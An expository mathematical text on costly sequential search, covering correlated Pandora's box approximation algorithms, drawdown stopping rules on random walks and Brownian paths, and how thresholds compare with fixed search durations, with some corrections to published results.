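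The ratio against the best fixed set is just 1.58, because an order that does as well as the best set is easy to compute, and the only loss comes from deciding when to stop. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can achieve a ratio below 1.278 against this benchmark, even with a fully adaptive policy.

### Recalculated reservation values

Gergatsouli and Tzamos (2023), in *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations*, get a better ratio with a much simpler method. They keep Weitzman's rule and recalculate the reservation values after opening each box.

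When boxes hold prices, a low reservation value is good. It is the price z at which the searcher is indifferent between paying z and opening the box first to look for something cheaper:

c = E[max(z − X, 0)]

At each step, she calculates z for every box from her current beliefs and opens the box with the lowest z. If the price inside is no higher than that z, she stops. Otherwise she updates her beliefs, sets that box's cost to 0 because she can return to it for free, and starts again. If the boxes are independent, the updates don't change her beliefs about the closed boxes, so the method is Pandora's rule.

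She can make a partial update, which uses only the fact that the price was too high for her to stop, or a full update, which uses the exact price. The difference matters in the following example, where box 1 costs 2 to open, boxes 2 and 3 cost 3 each, and the three scenarios are equally likely.

| Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds | Box 3 holds | Total cost, partial updates | Total cost, full updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
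| 0 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 0 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| 21 | 30 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| | | Average | 5 | 4 |

At the start, the reservation values are 6 for box 1 and 9 for each of the others, so she opens box 1. If she does not find the 0, partial updates give boxes 2 and 3 the same reservation value of 6, and she may have to open both. With full updates, she goes straight to box 2 if she found a price of 20 and to box 3 if she found 21.

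Partial updates always produce a fixed order, because she learns only that she has not stopped yet from each failure. Here they produce the best fixed order, but full updates do better than any fixed order.

Gergatsouli and Tzamos prove a ratio of at most 4.43 for partial updates and at most 5.83 for full updates, both against the best fixed order. The limit for full updates may be higher because its proof is harder to tighten, and the example shows that partial updates aren't necessarily the better choice.

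Neither version is optimal, because both still skip a box like S in the earlier example, which is worth opening only for its clue.

### Why the ratio is constant

The proof starts from another way to calculate a reservation value when all scenarios are equally likely. Each group of the remaining scenarios gives a value equal to the cost of opening the box divided by the group's share of those scenarios, plus the average price that the box holds in the group. The reservation value is the lowest of these values. Once box 1 has failed in the example, box 2 holds 0 in one of the two remaining scenarios, which gives 3/½ + 0 = 6.

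The searcher stops at this box in the scenarios that form the group with the lowest result. The formula assigns the full cost of opening the box to these scenarios, including the cost she pays in scenarios where she continues. Her average total cost is therefore the average reservation value of the boxes at which she stops. In the example, this is (6 + 6 + 3)/3 = 5 with partial updates and (6 + 3 + 3)/3 = 4 with full updates.

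The proof must still show that these reservation values can't be much higher than the benchmark's costs. At any step, take the 59 per cent of the remaining scenarios in which the benchmark spends least on opening boxes, and let c* be the most it spends on opening in any of them. Then keep the 71 per cent of these in which it pays the lowest prices. This group makes up 41 per cent of the remaining scenarios.

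Because the benchmark has a fixed order, a single series of boxes costing at most c* in total is enough for the whole group. At least one box in the series must have a reservation value no higher than c*/0.41 plus the group's average price. The searcher opens the box with the lowest reservation value, so the same bound applies to the box she opens.

The benchmark also has to pay in the scenarios left out of the group. In 41 per cent of the remaining scenarios it spends at least c* on opening boxes, and in another 17 per cent it pays a price at least as high as any in the group. Summed over all steps, the searcher's total is at most 1/(0.41 × 0.41) times the benchmark's opening costs plus 1/0.17 times the prices it pays. With unrounded percentages, which were chosen to make the two factors equal, both are 5.83. A more careful count of the prices lowers the ratio for partial updates to 4.43.

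The argument fails against a fully adaptive benchmark, which may open different boxes depending on what it has found. The boxes it opens across all scenarios can together cost far more than those it opens in any one scenario.

### Learning the rule from past cases

So far, the searcher has known the joint distribution of the prices. In practice, she may only have a sample of past cases, each listing the price in every box. Gergatsouli and Tzamos show that such a sample is enough for partial updates. If all boxes cost the same to open, the number of cases she needs grows only polynomially with the number of boxes and the precision she wants. With high probability, the policy she calculates from the sample has a ratio as close to 4.43 as she likes.

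This works because a policy with partial updates consists of one order for opening the boxes and one threshold for each box. The searcher only has to estimate how well each such policy performs, which takes far less data than learning how every price depends on every other.

She can't learn full updates this way. If prices can take any value between 0 and 1, the price in the first box will almost certainly differ from every price in her sample, so she will have no past cases from which to update her beliefs. Chawla and colleagues make the same point about fully adaptive plans in general. Prices in the first few boxes may encode which box has the best price, and she can't learn an arbitrary code from examples unless the same combinations of prices keep coming up.

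Very unequal costs are also a problem. Suppose the first box costs almost nothing and holds 0 except in one case in a million, while the other boxes cost a million each. The order of the other boxes matters only in that rare case, but that case accounts for nearly all of the expected cost. A sample of a few thousand cases would probably not include it.

### The best possible ratio for a fixed order

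Min-sum set cover is a special case of the search problem in which every price is either 0 or prohibitive, so its limit of 4 applies here too. An adaptive order doesn't help in this case, because a searcher who has found only prohibitive prices has learned only that she must keep searching. Gergatsouli and Tzamos point out that no fast method can guarantee a ratio below 4 against the best fixed order unless P = NP.

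Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025) reach this limit in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*. Like Chawla and colleagues, they first solve an easier version in which the searcher can open fractions of boxes. They then use the solution to draw a random order in which boxes opened early in that solution tend to come early.

Under their stopping rule, the searcher takes a box roughly when her spending on the others has reached that box's price plus its opening cost. If she has spent 20 on other boxes, she accepts a box that cost 3 to open and holds a price of 17 or less. The random order is designed so that, after spending 20, she should expect to spend about another 20 before the next good box turns up, so she would do no better by waiting for it even if it were free.

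The ratio can't be improved for a fixed order, but it is a worst-case bound. The analysis by Bansal and colleagues needs the full factor of 4 only when prices and individual opening costs are tiny compared with the time it takes to find the right box, as in set cover.

### Competing with a fully adaptive plan

In *Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations*, Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2021) use the strongest benchmark, which is the best fully adaptive plan. They give the searcher a complete list of the m possible scenarios and their probabilities, so the searcher doesn't need to learn from samples.

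They show that the problem is then almost equivalent to a diagnosis problem called the uniform decision tree. A doctor knows that a patient has one of m equally likely diseases and wants to identify it with as few tests as possible on average. Scenarios correspond to diseases, and opening a box corresponds to running a test. Unlike the doctor, the searcher can stop at a low price without knowing which scenario she is in. Even so, a fast method with a good ratio for either problem yields one for the other with nearly the same ratio.

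Moving from diagnosis to search requires deciding when a price is low enough. The policy works in phases, each with a target price T. In each phase, the searcher looks for a price of at most T and gives up once she has spent T on opening boxes, so the phase costs her at most 2T. Each T is just high enough for her to succeed in at least 80 per cent of the remaining scenarios. The targets rise from phase to phase, but she reaches the second phase at most 20 per cent of the time and the third at most 4 per cent.

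The resulting fast methods have a ratio that grows with the logarithm of m. Researchers have neither found a fast method with a constant ratio for the diagnosis problem nor proved that none exists. Because of the equivalence, the same is true of the search problem. Much slower methods that still take less than exponential time can achieve a constant ratio.

Later work on diagnosis has simplified the methods and reduced the constants, but the ratios still grow with the logarithm of the number of diseases, m. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (2025) proves a ratio of 8 ln m for tests with unequal costs and diseases with unequal probabilities. For equally likely diseases, *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (2026) cites a ratio of 4 ln m, which is about 28 for a thousand diseases.

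Chawla and colleagues do get a constant ratio for one kind of correlation, in which prices are independent once the searcher knows which of m states the world is in. The job seeker's unfamiliar town is an example, with two states, poor and rich. The researchers' method requires that, between any two states, each box's distribution is either identical or differs by at least some minimum amount, so that the searcher can tell the states apart after a limited number of openings. The running time grows very quickly as the number of states increases or the minimum difference shrinks, so the method is practical only for a few clearly different states.

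## Search along a Brownian path

Search among correlated options has an exact solution when the options lie in a line, neighbouring options have similar values, and the searcher must explore them in order from one end. The simplest case, a walk in equal steps, requires only arithmetic.

### A walk in steps of one

A company is looking for the best place to mine along a vein of ore. It starts from a point worth 0, which is also its fallback, and drills at evenly spaced points from there. Each new point is worth 1 more or 1 less than the one before, with equal probability, and costs c to drill. The company can stop at any time and mine the best point it has found.

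Suppose the company follows a drawdown rule and stops as soon as the latest value is d below the record. With d = 5, it might find the values 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The last value is 5 below the record of 3, so the company stops after ten drillings and goes back to the point worth 3.

The average result of this rule depends on what happens after each record. The value eventually either rises by 1, which sets a new record, or falls by d, which ends the search. Steps up and down are equally likely, so the average change is zero. A rise of 1 is therefore d times as likely as a fall of d, and the search ends at any given record with probability 1/(d + 1). On average, the company reaches d + 1 records before it stops, including the starting point, so the final record is d on average.

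A fair walk takes d steps on average to rise by 1 or fall by d, whichever happens first. The company therefore drills d(d + 1) times on average, and its expected payoff is

d − cd(d + 1)

Raising the drawdown from d − 1 to d adds 1 to the expected record and 2d to the expected number of drillings. This is worthwhile as long as the added drilling cost, 2cd, is at most 1, so the best d is the largest whole number less than or equal to 1/(2c). If each drilling costs 0.09, then 1/(2c) is about 5.6 and the best d is 5.

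| Drawdown d | Expected record | Expected drillings | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 1.92 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 | 2.30 |
| 7 | 7 | 56 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 10 | 110 | 0.10 |

A company that applies Weitzman's formula to the next point alone looks only one step ahead and stops much too early. When the latest value is X, the next point's reservation value z solves 0.09 = ½(X + 1 − z), so z = X + 0.82. At a record, z is above the record and the company drills. After a single fall, z is 0.18 below the record and the company stops. This is the drawdown rule with d = 1, which earns 0.82 instead of 2.30. The calculation leaves out what later drillings could add. After one fall, the next drilling can at best match the record, but the one after that can beat it.

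So far we have compared drawdown rules only with one another. To show that no other policy does better, we write down how much the company can expect to gain, after costs, by continuing with the best drawdown rule instead of stopping now.

| Distance below the record | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from continuing | 2.30 | 1.48 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0 |

Each number up to a distance of 4 is the average of the company's expected gains after a step up and a step down, minus the cost of 0.09. For example, the number at a distance of 3 is ½ × 0.84 + ½ × 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.38. At a distance of 5, drilling once more would bring ½ × 0.10 − 0.09 = −0.04, so the company should stop, and drilling is even less useful further down. Whatever the company does, the record plus the number in the table, minus the costs so far, never rises on average. This total starts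 at 2.30, so no policy can earn more than that on average.

### From the walk to a continuous path

Suppose the company takes steps of ½ instead of 1. The standard deviation of a sum of independent steps grows only with the square root of their number, so the company needs four new steps to match the variation of one old step. If four new drillings together take as long and cost as much as one old drilling, each costs 0.0225. The same calculation as before gives the following results.

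| Step size | Best drawdown | Payoff | Payoff when looking one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.30 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 2.53 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.73 | 0.10 |
| Limit | 5.56 | 2.78 | 0 |

As the steps shrink, the payoff from the best rule approaches a limit, but the payoff from looking only one step ahead goes to zero. This is because a searcher who looks only one step ahead stops after the first fall, however small.

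In the limit, the walk becomes a Brownian path, a continuous random path whose changes are independent of its past. The change over a stretch of length t is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ√t. The latest value is therefore the best forecast of every later value, though the forecast becomes less certain further along the path. The path is also so jagged that, from a record, it both rises above and falls below that record within any interval, however short.

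Callander (2011), in *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error*, used a Brownian path to represent the unknown link between choices and outcomes. The path is fixed before the search begins, and people discover its values by trying different choices. In Callander's model, they also see their predecessors' choices and the results. Bardhi and Callander, in *Learning in a Correlated World*, survey the literature on correlated learning and report that a Brownian path is the most common way to model such links.

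Urgun and Yariv (2020), in *Retrospective Search*, studied a single searcher who plans ahead. They later added discounting in *Contiguous Search* (2024), and the final version (2025) appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy*. The simplest form of their model has no discounting and a constant σ. (Their searcher can also change σ, her search speed, at a cost.)

The searcher starts at X = 0, with a record of M = 0. As she moves along the path she sees its value X exactly, and she pays c per unit of time. She can't skip ahead or choose another direction. When she stops, at a time τ of her choice, she collects the record. She wants to make

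E[M at time τ − cτ]

as large as possible. The path has no drift, meaning that moving along it does not in itself make values better or worse on average.

Bardhi and Callander describe optimal search by a forward-looking searcher with correlated options as "daunting and largely open", a remark that Morozov (2026) quotes in *Space Exploration*. Searching along a path in a fixed order removes much of this difficulty, because the searcher only has to decide when to stop.

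### Deriving the drawdown rule

The mathematics of this decision predates the economic model. Peskir (1998), in *Optimal Stopping of the Maximum Process*, solved the problem of when to stop following a random path if the reward is the highest value reached so far and continuing has a cost. Jacka had already solved special cases, as had Dubins, Shepp and Shiryaev. Peskir's solution covers a broad class of continuous random paths, including ones with drift, and allows the cost to depend on the path's current value.

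Let V(M, X) be the expected payoff from searching optimally from now on, when the record is M and the latest value is X. For each record M, the searcher should quit when X falls to some lower value g(M), and the problem is to find g.

We start with a searcher who is below her record but above the quitting level. Over a very short time, her record stays the same and X goes up or down by a small amount h, with equal probability. As in the walk, V must equal the average of its two neighbouring values minus the cost of the step. That average differs from V itself by about ½h² times the second derivative of V with respect to X. A step of size h takes h²/σ² units of time and so costs ch²/σ². Setting the two equal gives

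second derivative of V = 2c/σ²

So V is a quadratic function of X, and two conditions at the quitting level determine it completely.

The first condition is that V equals M when X is g(M), because a searcher who quits collects her record. The second is that V is flat at that point, which is called smooth fit. Suppose V rose at an angle just above the quitting level. A searcher at that level could take one more small step, moving X up or down by h. If X rose, she would gain an amount proportional to h, and if it fell, she could still quit with M. The step would cost an amount proportional to h², which is much smaller than h when h is tiny, so she would be wrong to quit at that level.

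The quadratic that meets both conditions is

V = M + (c/σ²)(X − g(M))²

The last condition applies when the searcher stands at her record. The path is about to rise above it, so a very slightly higher record would make no difference to her. V must therefore stay the same, to a first approximation, when M rises slightly and X does not. Taking the derivative of V with respect to M and setting it to zero at X = M gives

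1 − (2c/σ²)(M − g)g′ = 0

where g′ is the rate at which the quitting level rises with the record. Rearranging,

g′ = σ²/(2c(M − g))

This equation has many solutions, and Urgun and Yariv give a simple reason for choosing one of them. If every value on the path were higher by the same amount, the searcher's payoff would be higher by that amount whatever she did, so her decisions should not change. The quitting level must therefore always be the same distance d below the record. It then rises one for one with the record, so g′ is 1, and the equation gives

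d = σ²/(2c)

The random walk gives the same formula. If each step has size h and costs ch²/σ², the best drawdown is about σ²/(2ch) steps, which is a distance of about σ²/(2c).

Peskir needed a more general way to choose, since the argument about shifting all the values fails if the cost depends on X. His maximality principle selects the highest quitting level that solves the equation and always stays below the record. Here, that is the solution with a constant drawdown of σ²/(2c). A solution that starts closer to the record rises faster than the record and eventually meets it, so a searcher who followed it would stop while X was at a record. That is never right, because by going on until X had moved a small distance h either way, she would gain at least h/2 on average, at a cost proportional to h². A solution that starts further away falls ever further behind the record, and a searcher who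 followed it would have infinite expected costs.

### What the search yields

Under the drawdown rule, the searcher always quits when the path is exactly d below her record. The path starts at 0 and has no drift, so its value when she quits averages 0. Her expected record is therefore d.

The final record follows an exponential distribution. Each time the searcher reaches a new record, her chance of improving on it by any given amount before she quits is the same as it was at the start. The probability that she finishes with a record above m is therefore e^(−m/d). Half of all searches end with a record below 0.69d, and a few very good ones raise the average to d.

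Urgun and Yariv show that the expected duration is d²/σ², so the full results are:

| | Formula | With σ = 2 and c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawdown | σ²/(2c) | 4 |
| Expected record | σ²/(2c) | 4 |
| Expected duration | σ²/(4c²) | 4 |
| Expected payoff | σ²/(4c) | 2 |

The numbers in the last column could describe a vein that costs $500,000 a kilometre to explore and whose change in value over a kilometre has a standard deviation of $2 million. The company should stop when the latest value is $4 million below the best found so far. On average, it explores 4 kilometres, spends $2 million and finds a site worth $4 million.

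Whatever σ and c are, the searcher spends on average half of the expected record on searching. Cheaper search therefore leads her to spend more. If exploration cost $250,000 a kilometre, the company would let the value fall by $8 million before quitting and would explore 16 kilometres on average, for $4 million. Its expected spending and expected payoff would both be twice what they were before.

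The formula for V also covers a company that already owns a site worth more than the start of the vein. If the site is worth $1 million more, the search begins with a drawdown of 1, and exploring adds only (0.5/4) × 3², or about $1.1 million, to what the company has. If the site is worth $4 million more, the company should not explore the vein.

Longer searches tend to end with better finds. On a Brownian path, the correlation between the duration and the final record is about 0.82, and in the walk with d = 1, the record is always one less than the number of drillings. Urgun and Yariv state that the length of a search does not help predict its result. They argue that the expected record is d for every duration, which is wrong because the value at which the searcher quits averages 0 over all searches, but not over searches of a given length.

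### Stopping on bad news

When options are independent and drawn from the same distribution, the searcher stops once she finds a high enough value, but on a Brownian path she stops once the latest value falls far enough below the best so far. *Constrained Retrospective Search* (Urgun and Yariv, 2020) compares the two cases. Suppose each independent draw costs 0.09 and comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By the paper's formula, the searcher should take the first value above 0.96. On a Brownian path with the same standard deviation and cost per unit of time, she should continue however high the value rises and stop only when it has fallen 5.56 below its highest point so far.

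The difference arises because the latest value helps predict the next ones on a path, but not when draws are independent. A high value always raises what the searcher can keep, but on a path it also means that the points just ahead are probably good. She has the best chance of setting a new record soon when she is already at the record. When the value is far below the record, the path has to climb back to it before she gains anything, and she pays search costs the whole way.

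This reversal arises because news on a path is mainly about the next stretch, and a searcher who has to explore in order can't get past a bad stretch without paying to explore it. It doesn't depend on treating time as continuous, since the company in the walk also stops on bad news. Not every kind of correlation produces it, however. Rothschild's shopper, who doesn't know the distribution of prices, learns about the whole market from each price she sees, and she still stops when a price is low enough given what she has learned.

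The level at which the searcher quits rises with her record. In the walk with d = 5, a company that has found nothing better than 0 keeps searching until the value falls to −5, while one that has found a 10 stops when the value falls back to 5. The first company would continue at 5, because that would be a new record. Under Pandora's rule, by contrast, the searcher's standard falls as she works through her list.

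Urgun and Yariv describe the searcher as becoming more demanding as her discoveries improve. The level at which she quits does rise, but success does not make her more likely to quit. After each new record, she will accept the same fall as before and can expect the same further gain.

The drawdown rule still fits Weitzman's terms if we treat the unexplored path as a single box. The formula for V shows that a searcher at X is indifferent between stopping and continuing when her record is X + d. The path therefore has a reservation value of X + σ²/(2c), and she should stop once her record reaches it. Unlike the reservation value of an independent closed box, this value changes with every discovery. It is also much higher than the reservation value of the next point alone, because it includes the option to keep searching from there.

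### Why the searcher needs recall

With an endless supply of identical independent boxes, the searcher always takes the last one she opened. On a Brownian path, the latest value is d below the record when she quits, so she always goes back to take the record.

Without recall, the searcher could take only the value at which she stopped. Because the path has no drift, she would get 0 on average whatever her stopping rule, and she would have to pay for the search, so she would not start. With recall, she can take the highest value found so far. A new high raises the amount she can collect, and a fall does not reduce it, although she may then have to search for longer to reach another high.

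This argument assumes that she can't return to her fallback either. If she could return to the starting value of 0 but to no other earlier point, her best plan in the walk with a cost of 0.09 would be to stop at 3 or −3, whichever came first. She would be equally likely to end with 3 or 0, and the walk would take nine steps on average, so her expected net payoff would be 1.5 − 0.81 = 0.69, compared with 2.30 under full recall. On a Brownian path, the option to return only to the start is worth exactly a quarter as much as full recall, σ²/(16c) instead of σ²/(4c). She would also stop on good news again, because she would lose a good value if she walked past it.

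An observer should be careful about treating a return to an earlier option as a sign of poor planning. De los Santos and colleagues counted returns to earlier bookshops as evidence against a model with identical, independent stores. Urgun and Yariv point out that when options are correlated, a searcher who stops after a poor find or goes back to an earlier one may be behaving optimally.

Recall lets the searcher take an earlier discovery, but if she returned to her best point and explored again from there, she would only retrace the same path. Urgun and Yariv explain this by comparing her to someone driving through an unfamiliar city in search of a restaurant. The driver can go back to a restaurant she passed earlier, but driving down the same streets again will only take her past the same restaurants. If a new path did begin at the best point each time, the searcher would want to go back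 after every fall in value, however small, and the problem would no longer make sense in continuous time.

### Mineral veins and drug doses

Urgun and Yariv's main examples are mineral prospecting and the search for the best dose of a drug. Minerals often lie along a vein, which the search follows, and neighbouring plots tend to resemble each other. A company can return to the best plot after exploring poorer ones. Urgun and Yariv cite research by Hodgson in which a similar correlation, with normally distributed values, helps to explain patterns of oil exploration.

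That research supports the model's assumption of correlation more than its assumption of a fixed order. A company that can drill anywhere along a vein may prefer to skip a poor stretch, which the model does not allow. The model also counts only the best find, which suits a company with the money or equipment to develop only one site, but not a company that can mine several.

In drug trials, the order has a firmer basis. According to Urgun and Yariv, the US Food and Drug Administration requires researchers to increase doses gradually, so they can't jump to a distant dose. Some early trials score each dose by weighing how well it works against how toxic it is. Small changes in dose usually change this score only slightly, and the score can rise and fall as the dose increases. When the trial ends, researchers can choose any dose they have tested. Under the drawdown rule, they would stop raising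 the dose once its score fell far enough below the best so far.

Urgun and Yariv say that this resembles a stopping procedure that Thall and Cook proposed for such trials in 2004, and that researchers have used procedures of this type for several recent drugs, including the cancer drug imatinib. The model assumes that a trial reveals the exact score of a dose, but researchers estimate it from a limited number of patients, so a low score may be bad luck. They also know something about the shape of the path in advance, because higher doses are generally more toxic. On a Brownian path, by contrast, the searcher never has a reason to expect the next stretch to be worse than the point she has reached.

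In both examples, the evidence shows that poor results discourage further search. Many other rules would have the same effect, including one that stops at a fixed low value. To test the drawdown rule, one would need to compare searches with different records and see whether those with higher records stopped at correspondingly higher values.

The 2020 paper also mentions firms such as Toyota that improve their products in small steps, but the model fits this example less well. If a change makes a product worse, engineers can usually go back to the best version and try a different change. They then have a new path to explore, whereas a prospector who returns to her best well finds the same ground around it as before.

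## What thresholds and fixed durations cost

The drawdown rule requires the searcher to keep comparing the latest value with the record. Many people use cruder plans. Some stop when they reach a target, as they should when options are independent. Others search for a period fixed in advance. In *Constrained Retrospective Search*, Urgun and Yariv cite design freezes in product development, research grants and academic tenure deadlines as examples.

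On a Brownian path, the payoff of each plan is a multiple of K = σ²/c, which is twice the best drawdown. The drawdown rule earns K/4. For the mineral vein that costs $500,000 a kilometre to explore, K is $8 million, so the rule earns $2 million.

### A duration fixed in advance

Suppose the searcher commits to exploring for a time T. If the path reaches some level m before T, it is equally likely to end above or below m. The record is therefore at least m twice as often as the final value is, so it has the same distribution as the final value without its sign. The final value is normal with a standard deviation of σ√T, which makes the expected record σ√(2T/π) and the payoff

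σ√(2T/π) − cT

The expected profit from a search of fixed duration T is largest when T = σ²/(2πc²). The expected record is then K/π and the search costs half of that, leaving K/(2π), or about 0.159K. This is 2/π, or 64 per cent, of what the drawdown rule earns. In the vein, the company would explore 2.55 kilometres and earn $1.27 million on average. In the walk with steps of 1 and a cost of 0.09, the best fixed number of drillings is 19, which earns 1.31, compared with 2.30 under the drawdown rule.

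Urgun and Yariv derive the same two payoffs and describe the comparison correctly in their introduction. However, the ratio in their last corollary is inverted, which would imply that the searcher gains by restricting her own choices.

A deadline does less harm than a fixed duration if the searcher may stop before it. A design freeze, for example, sets the latest date for changes, but a team whose recent versions are far worse than its best one can stop sooner. The 36 per cent loss applies to a searcher who can neither stop early nor continue past the set time.

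### The most a search of given length can find

The ratio 2/π comes from a general limit. If a search lasts t on average, its expected record can't exceed σ√t, whatever the stopping rule. Dubins, Gilat and Meilijson (2008), in *On the expected diameter of an L2-bounded martingale*, credit this result to Dubins and Schwarz. Obłój, in *The maximality principle revisited*, gives a proof that takes one line:

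E[M] = E[M − X] ≤ √E[(M − X)²] = √E[X²] = σ√t

The first step holds because X averages 0 when the search ends. The second holds because an average is never larger than the square root of the average square. The third holds because the squared drawdown and the squared value both grow by σ² per unit of time on average.

Therefore no rule can earn more than σ√t − ct, which is at most K/4. The drawdown rule reaches this limit because the drawdown is always exactly d when the search ends, so its average equals its root mean square. This is a second proof that the rule is optimal.

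After a fixed duration, by contrast, the drawdown varies widely. The searcher sometimes stops close to the record, when she should have continued, and sometimes pays to keep searching far below it. Her expected record is √(2/π), or 80 per cent, of the maximum possible for a search of that length. A rule that achieves a fraction a of that maximum has a payoff of a²K/4 at its best length, so the best fixed duration gives her 64 per cent of the optimal payoff.

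### A threshold

A searcher who stops only when the path reaches a level S above the start will reach it with probability 1, but the expected time is infinite. If she also quits when the path falls D below the start, the search takes DS/σ² on average. Without that lower level, the average is greater than DS/σ² for every D, so it can't be finite.

If the company in the vein stops only when it finds a site worth $1 million more than the start, half of its searches end within 0.55 kilometres and cost at most $275,000. But one in a hundred goes on for more than 1,590 kilometres and costs about $800 million or more. Because of these rare long searches, using a positive threshold with no rule for giving up is worse on average than not searching at all, as Urgun and Yariv point out.

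They add that upward drift changes this. If the path rises by μ per unit of time on average, the searcher takes S/μ on average to reach S and earns S − cS/μ on average. When μ exceeds c, every threshold is profitable, and higher thresholds earn more.

### A threshold with a way out

A natural repair is to keep both levels, so that the searcher stops at S or at −D and takes the record in either case. From a start at 0, the path reaches a level m before −D with probability D/(D + m). Adding up these probabilities for all m between 0 and S gives the expected record, and the payoff is

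D ln(1 + S/D) − DS/K

Raising S by a small amount adds D/(D + S) to the expected record for each unit and D/K to the cost. The two are equal when S + D = K. The same comparison for D gives

ln(1 + S/D) − S/(D + S) = S/K

With D = xK and S = (1 − x)K, this becomes −ln x = 2(1 − x). Apart from x = 1, which means not searching, the only solution is x = 0.203. The best levels are therefore S = 0.797K and D = 0.203K, and the payoff is x(1 − x)K, or 0.162K.

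The second level makes search worthwhile again, but it is barely better than a fixed duration because the quitting level doesn't rise with the record. In the vein, the company quits if the value falls by $1.6 million at the start, but once it has found a site worth $6 million, it quits only after a fall of $7.6 million. The drawdown rule allows a fall of $4 million in both cases.

A quitting level alone does no better than a threshold alone. As S grows without limit, the expected record grows only logarithmically in S, while the expected cost grows in proportion to S.

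Urgun and Yariv give a different formula for the two-level rule in a footnote and state that the best levels are equally far from the start. At equal levels, their term for the expected record is −0.10S, which is impossible because the record can't fall below 0. By the formula above, equal levels yield at most 0.120K. They are best only for the searcher described earlier who can return to her starting point but to no other point.

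| Rule on a Brownian path | Expected record | Expected cost | Payoff | Share of the best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawdown of 0.5K | 0.500K | 0.250K | 0.250K | 100% |
| Stop at 0.797K or −0.203K | 0.324K | 0.162K | 0.162K | 65% |
| Fixed duration | 0.318K | 0.159K | 0.159K | 64% |
| Stop at 0.347K or −0.347K | 0.240K | 0.120K | 0.120K | 48% |
| Threshold S alone | S | Infinite | Minus infinity | None |

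The drawdown rule does well even when the searcher sets it badly. A drawdown of xK earns x(1 − x)K, so any drawdown between 0.21K and 0.79K beats every other rule in the table. A searcher who overestimates K by half still earns 75 per cent of the best payoff.

### Independent draws

With independent draws, a threshold is the best rule, and a fixed number of draws is Stigler's original plan. Suppose each draw costs 0.01 and comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fallback is 0. The threshold z solves

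0.01 = φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))

where φ is the density of the distribution and Φ(z) the probability of a value below z. The solution is 1.94, which is also the expected payoff. The searcher makes 38 draws on average, ends with a value of 2.32 on average and pays 0.38.

A searcher who fixes the number of draws in advance, as Stigler's buyer does, needs to know the expected maximum for each number of draws. There is apparently no general formula for it, according to *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls* (2019), but it can be calculated numerically. The best number here is 40 draws, which gives an expected maximum of about 2.16 and a payoff of 1.76.

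The two plans use almost the same number of draws, but under the threshold rule the searcher stops after a good find. A searcher with a fixed number of draws would need 60 to match that rule's average find of 2.32.

The maximum grows slowly with the number of draws. In an example from *Sampling with Costs* (Skufca and ben-Avraham, 2015), a tenfold fall in the cost per draw raises the best fixed number of draws from 10 to 70, but the expected maximum only from 1.54 to 2.38. The exact number of draws therefore matters less when the cost per draw is low.

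| Cost per draw | Payoff of the best threshold | Best fixed number of draws | Payoff of that number | Share of the best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 3 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 0.09 | 0.96 | 6 | 0.73 | 76% |
| 0.01 | 1.94 | 40 | 1.76 | 91% |
| 0.001 | 2.72 | about 317 | 2.58 | 95% |
| 0.000001 | 4.42 | about 211,000 | 4.33 | 98% |

Urgun and Yariv state the opposite. According to their corollary, the ratio of the best payoff to the payoff from a fixed number of draws goes to infinity as the cost goes to zero. Their argument, in *Online Appendix for Constrained Retrospective Search* (Urgun and Yariv, 2020), is that the expected maximum of n draws can't exceed √(2 ln n). This bound is correct, but it doesn't establish a gap between the two payoffs, because the threshold rule's payoff has the same kind of limit.

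The ratio tends to 1 as the cost c of a draw falls to zero. For a positive threshold z, the right-hand side of the equation for z is less than e^(−z²/2), so the threshold and the best payoff are both below √(2 ln(1/c)) at any cost c. A searcher who buys 1/c draws spends 1 in total. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives the expected maximum of n normal draws as √(2 ln n) minus a correction that shrinks to zero, so her payoff is close to √(2 ln(1/c)) − 1. As c falls, the square root grows without limit and the 1 she spends becomes negligible beside it.

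Urgun and Yariv's manuscript dated January 2021 still contains this claim, the inverted ratio and the two-level formula. The errors don't affect their drawdown rule or their payoff for a fixed duration, but correcting the limit reverses their comparison. When the search cost is low, fixing the duration in advance loses almost none of the optimal payoff with independent normal draws, but 36 per cent of it on a Brownian path. The record on a Brownian path grows with the square root of time, so lowering the search cost only enlarges the scale of the problem and leaves the percentage loss unchanged.

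### When a fixed number can win

Biologists have compared the same two plans as accounts of how females choose mates. Wiegmann, Angeloni and colleagues (2013) recount in *Mate choice decisions by searchers* that Janetos judged the fixed number superior in 1980 and that Real set out in 1990 to show that Janetos was wrong. Real's position must be right under the assumptions made so far, because a searcher who decides after every draw, and can go back to any earlier one, could always choose to make exactly n draws.

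Independent draws can run side by side, but a searcher who makes them one at a time has to wait for each result. If each round adds a fixed delay cost, however many draws it contains, a single large round can beat one-at-a-time search. In the example with a cost of 0.01 per draw, one round of 40 draws beats the best one-at-a-time threshold once the delay costs more than about 0.006 per round. In *Optimal Search*, Morgan and Manning (1985) study searchers who choose both the number of rounds and the number of draws in each, so Stigler's plan and one-at-a-time search are special cases.

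The same trade-off arises with language models. A common way to improve a model's answer is to generate a fixed number of answers, score them and keep the best. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, instead use a Weitzman-style threshold learned as the scores come in. They reach the same average score with 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers. In the example above, with a known normal distribution, the saving was 37 per cent (38 draws instead of 60).

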